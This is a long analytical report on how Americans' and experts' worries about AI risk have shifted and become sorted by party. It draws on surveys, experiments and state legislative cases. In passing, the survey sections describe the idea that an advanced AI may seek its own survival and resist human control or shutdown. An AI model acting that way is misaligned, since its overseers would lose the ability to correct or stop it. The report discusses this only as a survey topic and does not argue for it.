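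When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates researchers' worry. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood the method and underestimate how robust it is. The public seems to be more worried than the experts. Hatz and colleagues cite a study in which American voters thought large-scale risks to society were more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

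Technology workers outside AI hold much the same views as everyone else. In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. Those who had worked in the industry were surer of their views, with only about 6% giving no opinion, compared with 14% of all adults. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between the technology workers in their public sample and the rest, but the sample included only about 64 such workers, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

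These expert surveys all date from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether researchers' views changed before the leaders of several AI companies asked for slower progress in September 2026.

### Whether learning the arguments makes people worry

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, who study how to stop AI systems from causing harm.

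Field found two clusters of opinion. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool. They expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think humans can switch off any that misbehave, and consider warnings of catastrophe overstated. In the other, people see advanced AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself and may resist control. The beliefs in each cluster tend to go together, but many respondents held some from both. Field reports that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

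The people least familiar with safety research were the least worried. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will also seek things like its own survival, because they help it reach that goal. The less familiar people were with this idea, the more they thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

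Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research. But the research could also attract people who are already worried, since people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to learn the field's vocabulary. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so worry did not rise with general knowledge of AI.

The small group of safety researchers may account for much of the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' agreement that these risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. From these figures, the correlation between being a safety researcher and agreeing is about −0.42. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence,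 which seems plausible, these correlations would produce one of −0.21 between knowing the idea and agreeing (−0.42 × 0.5), close to the −0.23 that Field found. Familiarity with the idea could therefore make almost no difference among the other respondents. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

Field tested the effect of arguments more directly by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. One was a warning by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, and another was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the different readings had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

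### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event.

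Before Soares spoke, the median listener put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similar disaster at about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Listeners were asked to assume that AI companies would face little interference, which probably raised their answers, but the estimate was probably high mainly because of who chose to attend. Also before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard's student association put that statement to undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed, which suggests that the audience's views were far from typical of the university.

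The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The median rose to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from bands up to 20 points wide, so the median could only jump from one band to the next.

Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This supports the view that hearing the arguments increases worry, at least among people with little previous exposure who have chosen to spend an hour on the subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They also asked their questions immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded within days.

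### Using AI and liking technology

Attitudes to technology predicted views of AI much better than party did in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, measured concern about AI and support for its development on seven-point scales. Holding other traits constant, people who used a tool such as ChatGPT were 0.26 points less concerned and 0.86 points more supportive than people who didn't. People who thought science could overcome almost any problem were also less concerned, while those who thought scientists should understand all the problems before releasing new AI were more concerned.

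Support for AI development was 0.38 points higher for each extra point of agreement that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate. That amounts to a difference of about 2.3 points (0.38 × 6) between the two ends of the agreement scale, whereas Democrats and Republicans differed by only 0.03 points.

The comparison is slightly biased against party. The question about Silicon Valley mentions AI, so it partly measures the attitude it is supposed to explain. Controlling for people's view of Silicon Valley may also hide some of party's effect. And the survey took place six months before Trump's election, after which Republicans and Democrats began to swap positions on AI.

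People who like technology may see less danger in it because of the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge things they consider beneficial to be less risky. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a study that found this tendency in both experts and the public. The experts' judgements varied widely between uses of AI, whereas the public rated nearly all uses with a similar, general concern. This suggests that technical knowledge helps people distinguish between uses but does not stop them from using the shortcut.

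Greater familiarity with AI does not necessarily increase trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no significant improvement in Americans' view of AI scientists between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more common in daily life. People thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists, mainly because they believed AI research was having unintended consequences.

Differences in chatbot use are unlikely to explain the party gap in worry about AI. In February 2026, 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots. Even if chatbot use made people much less worried, a 1-point difference could explain very little of the gap.

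### Why young adults use AI more and fear it more

In that survey, two-thirds of Americans under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet the youngest group was the most pessimistic. 48% of them expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the oldest group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* gives each age group's answers to its regular question about concern and excitement over AI. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

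| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2023 the oldest adults were 19 points more likely than the youngest to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. By 2026 the difference was 4 points. Concern therefore became less sorted by age during the same period in which Democrats overtook Republicans in concern. Both changes happened while the national figure stayed the same.

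People who use AI can be less worried about it than non-users even while overall worry rises with use. In an invented example, 20% of adults use AI, and 25% of users and 40% of non-users are mainly concerned, which makes 37% overall. A few years later, half of adults use it, and concern has risen to 45% among users and 59% among non-users, which makes 52% overall. The two overall figures match Pew's national figures for 2021 and 2026.

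Part of the rise among users may come from a change in who uses AI. Early users are mostly enthusiasts, while later ones include people who have little choice because of an employer, a teacher or competition with classmates. People can also find AI useful and still expect it to do harm. Among all adults, 30% told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. But a young person whose chatbot writes a good first draft may conclude that companies will soon hire fewer beginners.

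Young adults lean Democratic, so their growing worry probably widened the party gap slightly. If people under 30 made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans (again, invented figures), the 16-point rise in their concern since 2024 would have added 4 points to the share of Democrats who are concerned and 2.4 points to the share of Republicans, widening the gap by 1.6 points.

### People whose jobs AI might take

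There is little evidence on whether the people whose jobs AI threatens most are the most worried about it. Palm and colleagues asked people how much it would worry them if AI threatened a job they had trained for and enjoyed, but their analysis does not include how exposed each person's own job was. Income is a poor substitute for that measure, because well-paid people often do office work that a chatbot can partly do, but may also be better placed to profit from AI. In Pew's February survey, 33% of upper-income adults expected AI to harm society, compared with 42% of middle-income and 40% of lower-income adults. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, however, people with higher incomes were slightly more concerned after controlling for other traits.

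Workers can also misjudge their own exposure. McClain and colleagues report that 62% of AI experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over 20 years. If the experts are right, many drivers are exposed but not worried. A study that classified jobs by experts' forecasts would find a weaker link between exposure and worry than one that asked workers how exposed they felt. Self-reports are also flawed, because people who worry about AI in general are likely to say that their own job is in danger.

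None of these surveys shows whether exposure predicts worry within each party, but a rough calculation suggests that it probably isn't the main reason the parties differ. In Annenberg's spring survey, working Democrats were 18 points more likely than working Republicans to fear losing work to AI. If 60% of working Democrats and 45% of working Republicans had exposed jobs, and exposure added 20 points to the share who were worried in either party, exposure would explain 3 of those 18 points. It would explain 15 only if everyone in an exposed job were worried and nobody else was.

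Most of the 18 points must therefore come from Democrats and Republicans in similar jobs seeing different prospects, unless the jobs that Democrats and Republicans hold differ far more than in this example. Researchers could check this by recording survey respondents' occupations and comparing, say, Democratic and Republican accountants.

### Doomers and accelerationists

In the technology industry, some people have turned their view of AI risk into an identity. "Doomer" began as an insult for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and some of the people it describes have since adopted it. Their opponents include the effective accelerationists, who think faster technological progress is good and hard to stop. The movement began online in 2022, and many accelerationists added its abbreviation, "e/acc", to their names on social media. In 2023 Marc Andreessen published a manifesto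 arguing that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

Field describes the online argument as starting to turn tribal. When people meet, they exchange their P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and others infer from it which camp they belong to. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. P(doom) used this way comes close to the kind of group marker that Kahan thinks distorts reasoning.

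Doomers and accelerationists share the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, is inevitable. Many researchers doubt this and so belong to neither camp. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AGI was inevitable, 51% agreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Researchers who did not think AGI inevitable worried more about hype (10% against 2%).

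The labels do not correspond closely to party. Andreessen backed Trump in 2024, but Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, is also an AI optimist. Steve Bannon signed the same statement against superintelligence as many scientists whose politics differ from his. Field's survey did not cover party, so it cannot show whether researchers who see AI as a tool vote differently from those who see it as an agent. If Trump's voters came to associate acceleration with him and warnings with Democrats, the industry's labels could spread to people who have never heard of e/acc.

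### Experts with a stake in the answer

Kahan's argument that people lose little by being wrong about large risks needs some adjustment for experts. A researcher's reputation depends partly on being right, which should encourage accuracy. But it may be many years before anyone can tell who was right about an AI catastrophe, whereas employers and colleagues can reward or punish a researcher's opinion now.

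AI experts' views vary with their employment. Pew found that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies were also more likely to think that the public worries too much. Safety researchers, by contrast, have grants and jobs that depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and they were the most worried group in Field's survey.

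These patterns would also appear if nobody's reasoning were biased, because people who trust AI companies are more willing to work for them and people who fear a catastrophe are more likely to take up safety research. Following the same researchers as they changed jobs would help to separate the effect of the job from this self-selection, by showing whether people became less worried after joining a company or were less worried already.

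The readings barely changed experts' views, and Field suggests that the experts may have been defensive. A simpler explanation is that they already knew the arguments and so had no reason to change position. The Harvard audience fits this explanation, because people who had already heard more about the subject tended to raise their estimates less.

Self-interest also fails to predict some of what experts say. Roughly half of the AI practitioners in Loakman and Lin's small survey thought their field was doing society more harm than good. Loakman and Lin suggest that some may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. That could be true, but people who feel guilty about a well-paid job would also want to believe it.

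## Whether identity, party leaders or interests explain the change

Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did until about the end of 2024, but by early 2026 Democrats worried more. The change of president explains the timing of the reversal better than jobs, values or education do. But Donald Trump is both the president and a party leader who promotes AI, so it is hard to tell whether Republicans became less worried because their party held the presidency or because they adopted his opinion.

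The four main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen to views of AI |
|---|---|
| Incumbency effect | The party out of the White House worries more, especially about the government's own role, and the gap changes direction when the presidency changes hands |
| Elite cues | Views move after leaders take opposing positions, first among people who follow politics, and followers adopt the leader's actual policy |
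| Identity-protective cognition | The gap is widest among educated and numerate people, and it is slow to reverse |
| Economic interest | People whose jobs AI threatens worry more in both parties, and the gap changes when the parties' exposure does |

### The president's party

The incumbency effect fits the one change of president with good data. In June 2024, while Joe Biden was in office, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked partisans whether governments should immediately stop and forbid powerful AI systems for the time being. Among those who had read nothing about AI beforehand, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed. When Politico's pollster asked about a pause in September 2026, Trump voters were the less supportive group, by 44% to 58%. The questions differ, and the 2024 participants came from an online panel not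 meant to be representative. But the change of wording could explain the reversal only if it affected the two parties very differently.

The 2024 figure is surprising because Republicans were generally less keen than Democrats on regulating AI. One possible explanation for the figure is that a ban leaves less to the judgement of federal officials, whom many Republicans distrusted at the time.

Simple arithmetic can separate a lasting difference between the parties from the effect of who is president. Suppose the party gap is s + i under a Republican president and s − i under a Democrat, where s is the lasting difference and i is the incumbency effect. Then s is the average of the two gaps, and i is half the difference between them. The table applies this to three of Pew's questions.

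| Answer | Gap under Biden | Gap under Trump | Lasting difference (s) | Incumbency effect (i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 and 2026 (Pew Research Center) | −16 | 13 | −1.5 | 14.5 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies, 2024 and 2026 (Pew Research Center) | −1 | 12 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023 and 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | −13 | 1 | −6 | 7 |

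The effect is about twice as large on the question that names the government, as expected if people are partly judging who is in charge. But this method can't separate the effect of the presidency from that of anything else that changed between the two measurements, including any new alliance between Trump and the technology companies.

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey provides a check on the last row. It found Democrats 0.20 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI than Republicans. On a worry question that split the public evenly, this would be a gap of about −8 points, with Democrats less worried, and a margin of error of about 5 points. Trump was president then, so the table's figures predict a gap of −6 + 7, or +1. The prediction is off by about 9 points, more than chance in the 2018 sample would easily explain, although support for developing AI and worry about it are not quite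 the same attitude.

The incumbency effect may have been absent in 2018 because few people then connected AI with the president. But if Republicans were warier in 2018 for reasons unrelated to the president, the same reasons could explain why they were warier under Biden. The only clear evidence for the effect would then be the shift that began around Trump's second election.

The parties changed places in Jones's daily poll a month before Trump took office. This timing is consistent with the incumbency effect, because people can start to feel reassured as soon as they know their side has won.

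### What Trump's voters took from him

If Republicans were following Trump's cues, they should have adopted his policies, as many did in Barber and Pope's experiment. Trump's voters seem to have become more relaxed about AI without agreeing with him about rules for it. Politico's May poll found that few of them wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market.

Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that relied on AI developers' voluntary cooperation. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a poll a few weeks later found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted the government to formally review the most advanced models before their release. An advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, ran the poll, so the 12-point gap is more trustworthy than the high totals. The result fits the incumbency effect better than elite-cue theory, since people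 can trust a president to handle a problem without sharing his views on it. But many Republicans may not have known Trump's position, in which case it could not have influenced their answers.

Biden's support for AI safety rules seems to have had little effect on the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Eight months after his executive order on AI safety, support for halting AI was still 11 points higher among Republicans. If his support had made caution look like a Democratic cause, Republicans should have started moving away from it by then.

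Democrats got clearer signals from their own party in late 2025. The Nation reports that Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, which data centres had helped to push up, and that Abigail Spanberger won in Virginia after pledging to make data centres pay their own way. Three months later, Pew found Democrats more distrustful of AI companies than they had been in 2024. The campaigns may have contributed, but politicians also choose issues that already bother their voters. These candidates also talked more about electricity bills than about the dangers of AI.

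Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, challenges the idea that voters adopt their party leaders' views. He argues that when leaders make their differences clear, voters move to the party that already matches their own views. This process is probably too slow to explain the change on AI, though it may well describe decades of American politics. The share of Republicans who were mainly concerned about AI fell from 59% to 50% in 22 months. If 40% of people joining the party were mainly concerned, newcomers would have to make up 47% of all Republicans (9 / 19) to produce that fall alone. Most of the fall must have come from people who were Republicans all along.

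### Experiments with messages and messengers

Experiments could separate leaders' influence from everything else that changed in 2025. The most direct one would attribute the same AI policy to Democrats for some participants and to Republicans for others. No such experiment seems to have been published, though several come close.

In the 2024 study by Jungherr and colleagues, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, read the same about Republican candidates, or read nothing. Democrats who read about the deception became more supportive of halting AI, whichever party's candidates they read about. Partisans who read about their own side's deception thought it broke the rules of campaigning, but they didn't like their party any less. Their party loyalty didn't lead them to defend the technology, which suggests that views of AI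 were not yet part of party identity. The study could not show what happens when a party champions AI, because the texts described candidates misusing it.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits and others a text about its energy use. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, then asked participants to rate AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the average rating by about 21 points and the negative one lowered it by 29. The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so a text about energy use can change how people see AI in general.

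The texts had much less effect on policy views. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, on a scale of the same length, rose by 5 points after the negative text. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. Party leaders might still have influence, because a president shows people which side their party is on more clearly than scientists and journalists do.

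The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 voters for *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). The voters read statements by five public figures without being told who had made them.

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
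| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | The US should cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Voters didn't see the speakers' names, so the ranking shows which statements they liked but not whose opinion they would follow. The statements also differ in subject and strength, so it is easier to agree that engineers should have morals than that AI may be the best thing humans have ever made. Showing the names to a random half of the voters would have shown whether Republicans respond to the Pope's name or to Sacks's.

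Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment on candidates. They told each voter that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held a particular position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to support that candidate. Republican-aligned voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 said they were less likely to support Republican candidates who backed preemption, while those in Democratic states said they were more likely to. People are poor judges of how an issue would affect their vote, as the researchers acknowledge, but random assignment makes the comparison between positions more reliable. The experiment doesn't test elite cues, because it measures how a policy changes views of a candidate, not how a candidate or party changes views of a policy.

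To run that test, researchers could describe one policy, such as government review of powerful models before release, to three randomly assigned groups. One group would be told that Democrats proposed it, another that Republicans did, and the third would not be told who proposed it. Researchers should ask people how dangerous they think AI is as well as whether they support the policy, because people may reject the other party's bill without thinking AI any safer. Detecting a 10-percentage-point effect within one party takes about 400 people for each version (16 × 0.25 / 0.10²), or 2,400 for three versions and two parties. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

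Some participants should also read an explanation of what the policy would do. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested two ways to reduce the influence of party cues. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy weakened that influence, but encouraging people to think harder did not measurably weaken it. If this holds for AI, party labels should matter most while few voters know what the proposed rules contain. The experiment would need about four times as many people to detect whether the explanation changes the effect of a party label by 10 points.

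*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a registered experiment at Villanova University, was designed to have 600 to 800 people reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither, and then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social problems. The experiment was due to end on 1 November 2026, and the registry does not yet list results.

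Wang's trial is too small to rule out effects of an ordinary size, so identity could still matter a good deal even if Wang finds no effect. The trial has a good chance of detecting a difference in how groups respond only if that difference is at least 0.49 standard deviations. By comparison, the 22-point party gap on whether AI is developing too fast equals about 0.47 standard deviations.

### The missing poll on education

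Kahan's theory predicts that when a risk divides people by group, the gap between the parties grows with scientific knowledge and skill. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that curiosity about science, unlike knowledge and skill, does not seem to widen such gaps. Testing the theory for AI requires comparing the party gap between more and less educated people, or between people who follow politics closely and those who don't. No published poll seems to make either comparison.

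Pollsters probably already have the data to test whether the party gap on AI's pace differs by education. If half of each party in AP-NORC's September poll had a degree, the gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points among graduates and the same among everyone else, and the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of about 12 points. On climate change, McCright and Dunlap found a gap 15 points wider among graduates, so the poll could detect a difference that large.

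Kahan's theory and elite-cue theory both predict that once an issue has divided the parties, the partisan gap will be wider among graduates than among non-graduates, so finding that pattern would not help to choose between them. Finding a similar gap in both groups would be more informative, because it would suggest that people were simply trusting or distrusting the president, which takes no scientific knowledge and little interest in AI policy.

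Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials, the nearest available group to partisans who follow politics closely. Before party leaders had said much about AI, officials from different parties already differed widely on regulating it, but not on most of its dangers. They seem to have applied their general views on regulation to AI rather than judged its dangers along party lines.

Other evidence counts against Kahan's theory as the main explanation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that egalitarians viewed AI favourably in 2021, the opposite of what the theory predicts. People's values also change too slowly to explain a reversal within about two years.

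A defender of the theory could reply that AI came to mean something different to people whose values had not changed. In 2021 AI may have looked like the work of liberal Silicon Valley, and by 2025 like the project of Trump's wealthy allies. Axios reported a growing partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation, which fits that account. But if AI's meaning changed because politicians and executives changed sides, identity explains the reversal only together with elite cues. Identity may matter more from now on if friends and colleagues come to expect a particular view of AI from one another.

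### Jobs and incomes

If economic interest had caused the reversal, Democrats' jobs should have become more exposed to AI relative to Republicans' jobs. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) studied 17,369 American workers in a panel that Gallup surveys repeatedly. They scored each worker's occupation by how many of its tasks language models could do or speed up. In spring 2024, the average scores were 0.465 for Democrats and 0.443 for Republicans. At the end of 2025, they were 0.459 and 0.433, so the difference had hardly changed.

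In the 2024–25 data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a gap of 1 point. By the first quarter of 2026, Bloom and Makridis found a gap of 4.2 points. The gap could grow without any change in exposure if AI became a greater threat to exposed jobs, but the parties' exposure is too similar for this to explain much. The parties differ by 0.026 on the exposure scale, so even if moving from the bottom of the scale to the top added 50 points to the share of workers who expect to lose their jobs, the resulting gap would be only 1.3 points.

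Democrats were also more likely to use AI frequently at work in early 2026 (30.1%, compared with 25% of Republicans), though the gap became statistically insignificant once the researchers accounted for education. People who use AI are generally less worried about it, so this difference should have made Democrats less worried than Republicans.

The job gap is larger in other polls. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their job prospects or wages. Annenberg found an 18-point gap in worry about losing work. People may express their general feelings about AI more freely when asked about worry than about likelihood, although the three questions also covered different kinds of loss.

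Economic interest affects views of AI, but mostly in ways that don't follow party lines. Semafor reports a poll in which about 40% of workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. That gap of about 21 points is nearly as wide as the largest party gaps on AI's pace and risks. The Argument's *ChatGPT and the end of learning* also finds that age divides voters on AI more than party does.

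What people believe about the economy may matter more than their own circumstances. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar combinations of answers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, one of the researchers, describes four groups:

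- Complementers expect AI to help workers do their jobs.
- Substituters expect it to replace workers.
- Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains do not know what to expect.

Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Borwein and her colleagues found that these beliefs already followed party lines and concluded that politicians could easily exploit them. Dolan (2026) suggests in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views on such issues, but a survey taken at one time cannot show who influenced whom.

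The researchers collected their data in November 2023, when Republicans were still the more worried party. Their results show that party was connected to beliefs about AI before Trump returned to office, but they can't explain why the parties later changed places. Substituters' mix of policies doesn't fit neatly with either party, since Republicans are keener on limiting immigration and Democrats on regulating business, so a politician from either could appeal to them. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, Magistro plans to follow these beliefs over 18 months with four surveys of 2,000 people each and check whether the beliefs shift differently in each party.

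### Countries whose leaders sent different signals

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested whether people follow their government on AI safety, which would mean that Americans care less about it than Europeans do. The study used representative samples in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented policies that varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it favoured safety.

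The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, although the American government had spent the year promoting innovation. In China, where the state also promotes AI, the preference was weaker and could have been due to chance. This might reflect the enthusiasm of China's leaders, but people in fast-growing countries may also have more to hope for from AI. GeekWire reports that nearly nine in ten people in China trust AI, compared with barely a third of Americans, a much wider gap than any between the American parties.

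Neither left-right position nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI when the researchers combined the seven countries. This is good evidence that views of AI do not divide left from right everywhere, but weaker evidence about the United States, which supplied 14% of the respondents. If left and right differed by 20 points in America and not at all elsewhere, the gap in the combined sample would be about 3 points. Republicans and Democrats were also about equally worried about AI in daily life when Pew last asked before the survey.

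An earlier study in Taiwan, Wen and Chen's *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, found that ideology had only a limited influence on how people saw AI's benefits. The survey covered 502 people in February 2020, 79% of whom had a degree. Wen and Chen expected ideology to matter more as AI spread, but a single survey could not test that.

Leaders and voters can also have different ideas about AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematic differences in how they expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. The constituents had evidently not simply adopted their local politicians' views, though most people hear far more from national leaders.

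A better test would follow one country through a change of government in which both parties held similar views on AI. If supporters of the losing party still became more worried, the cause would more likely be their party's loss of power than a leader's views on AI.

### How closely AI resembles climate change

The prediction that AI will divide the parties as climate change did has weak support so far. Some party gaps on AI are about as wide as the climate gap was in the mid-2000s, but much of what made the climate gap last is missing in the case of AI.

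The widest partisan gaps in 2026 on AI's pace and risks were 22 to 24 points, less than half of today's gap on whether global warming has begun. The AI gap also varies much more with the question asked. In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties differed by only 5 points on whether AI would harm the country.

The party gap in Pew's question about concern over AI shifted by 14 points in 22 months, or nearly 8 points a year, while the climate gap grew by only about 3 points a year between 1997 and 2010. The AI shift may not last, though. The climate gap grew under George W. Bush and kept growing under Barack Obama, even though an incumbency effect should have narrowed it by making Republicans more worried. The AI gap changed direction around the only change of president for which Pew has figures from before and after, and no one can know yet whether it will change back under a Democrat.

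The American right is also more divided on AI than it became on climate change. By 2010, a Republican candidate who accepted climate science risked losing a primary. In Toscano and Stone's experiment on AI, the voters who turned against preemption were Republicans in the most Republican states, where an incumbent is most likely to lose office in a primary. Saunders thinks the party's pro-AI wing largely controls federal policy, but says his map of the factions describes politicians and donors, not ordinary voters.

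Limits on carbon dioxide threatened to eliminate jobs in mining and drilling and raise fuel prices for almost everyone. Strict AI rules would mainly cost technology companies and their investors, at least at first, though the rules could also delay cheaper goods and services. According to Brookings, AI is best at the research, coding and writing that better-educated, better-paid people do. Many of those people vote Democratic, so Republican voters have less of an economic reason to oppose AI rules than coal miners had to oppose climate policy.

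Higher prices could still turn people against AI rules. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues found in *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* that AI's effects on prices, not just on jobs, may be an important influence on public support for it. But concern about electricity prices currently favours restrictions, because voters blame data centres for higher bills. Opponents of climate policy, by contrast, could warn that it would raise those bills.

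Experts and companies also take different positions on AI than they did on climate change. Climate scientists broadly agreed that humans were warming the planet, while fossil-fuel companies paid for campaigns to dispute it. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and some of the most prominent warnings come from the heads of AI companies. This makes it harder for either party to present concern about AI as an attack on industry by scientists. Because researchers disagree, politicians can also easily find a respected expert to support them, whether they want to dismiss the danger or stress it.

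## Which signals and alliances would speed up or prevent sorting

State legislatures passed laws on AI before either national party had a clear position on it, so their debates offer some evidence of what divides politicians. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examined four cases from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators. They describe four triggers that can turn a new issue into a partisan dispute: competing definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue becomes part of.

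### Four triggers in three states

In Idaho, supporters of a bill on court software shifted their argument from bias to secrecy. Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 a Republican, Representative Chaney, proposed requiring such software to be free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a real problem, and the bill only narrowly got out of committee. Its supporters then stressed that nobody outside the companies could see how much weight the software gave each factor. They dropped the bias requirement and kept a rule opening documents about the software to public inspection. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

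Illinois lawmakers began to divide over AI in hiring when the rules became more demanding. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess a video interview. A 2021 amendment made employers report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they used only AI to decide whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

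Colorado's 2021 debate on insurers' use of AI drew witnesses whom legislators already associated with one party or the other. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or wanted large exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

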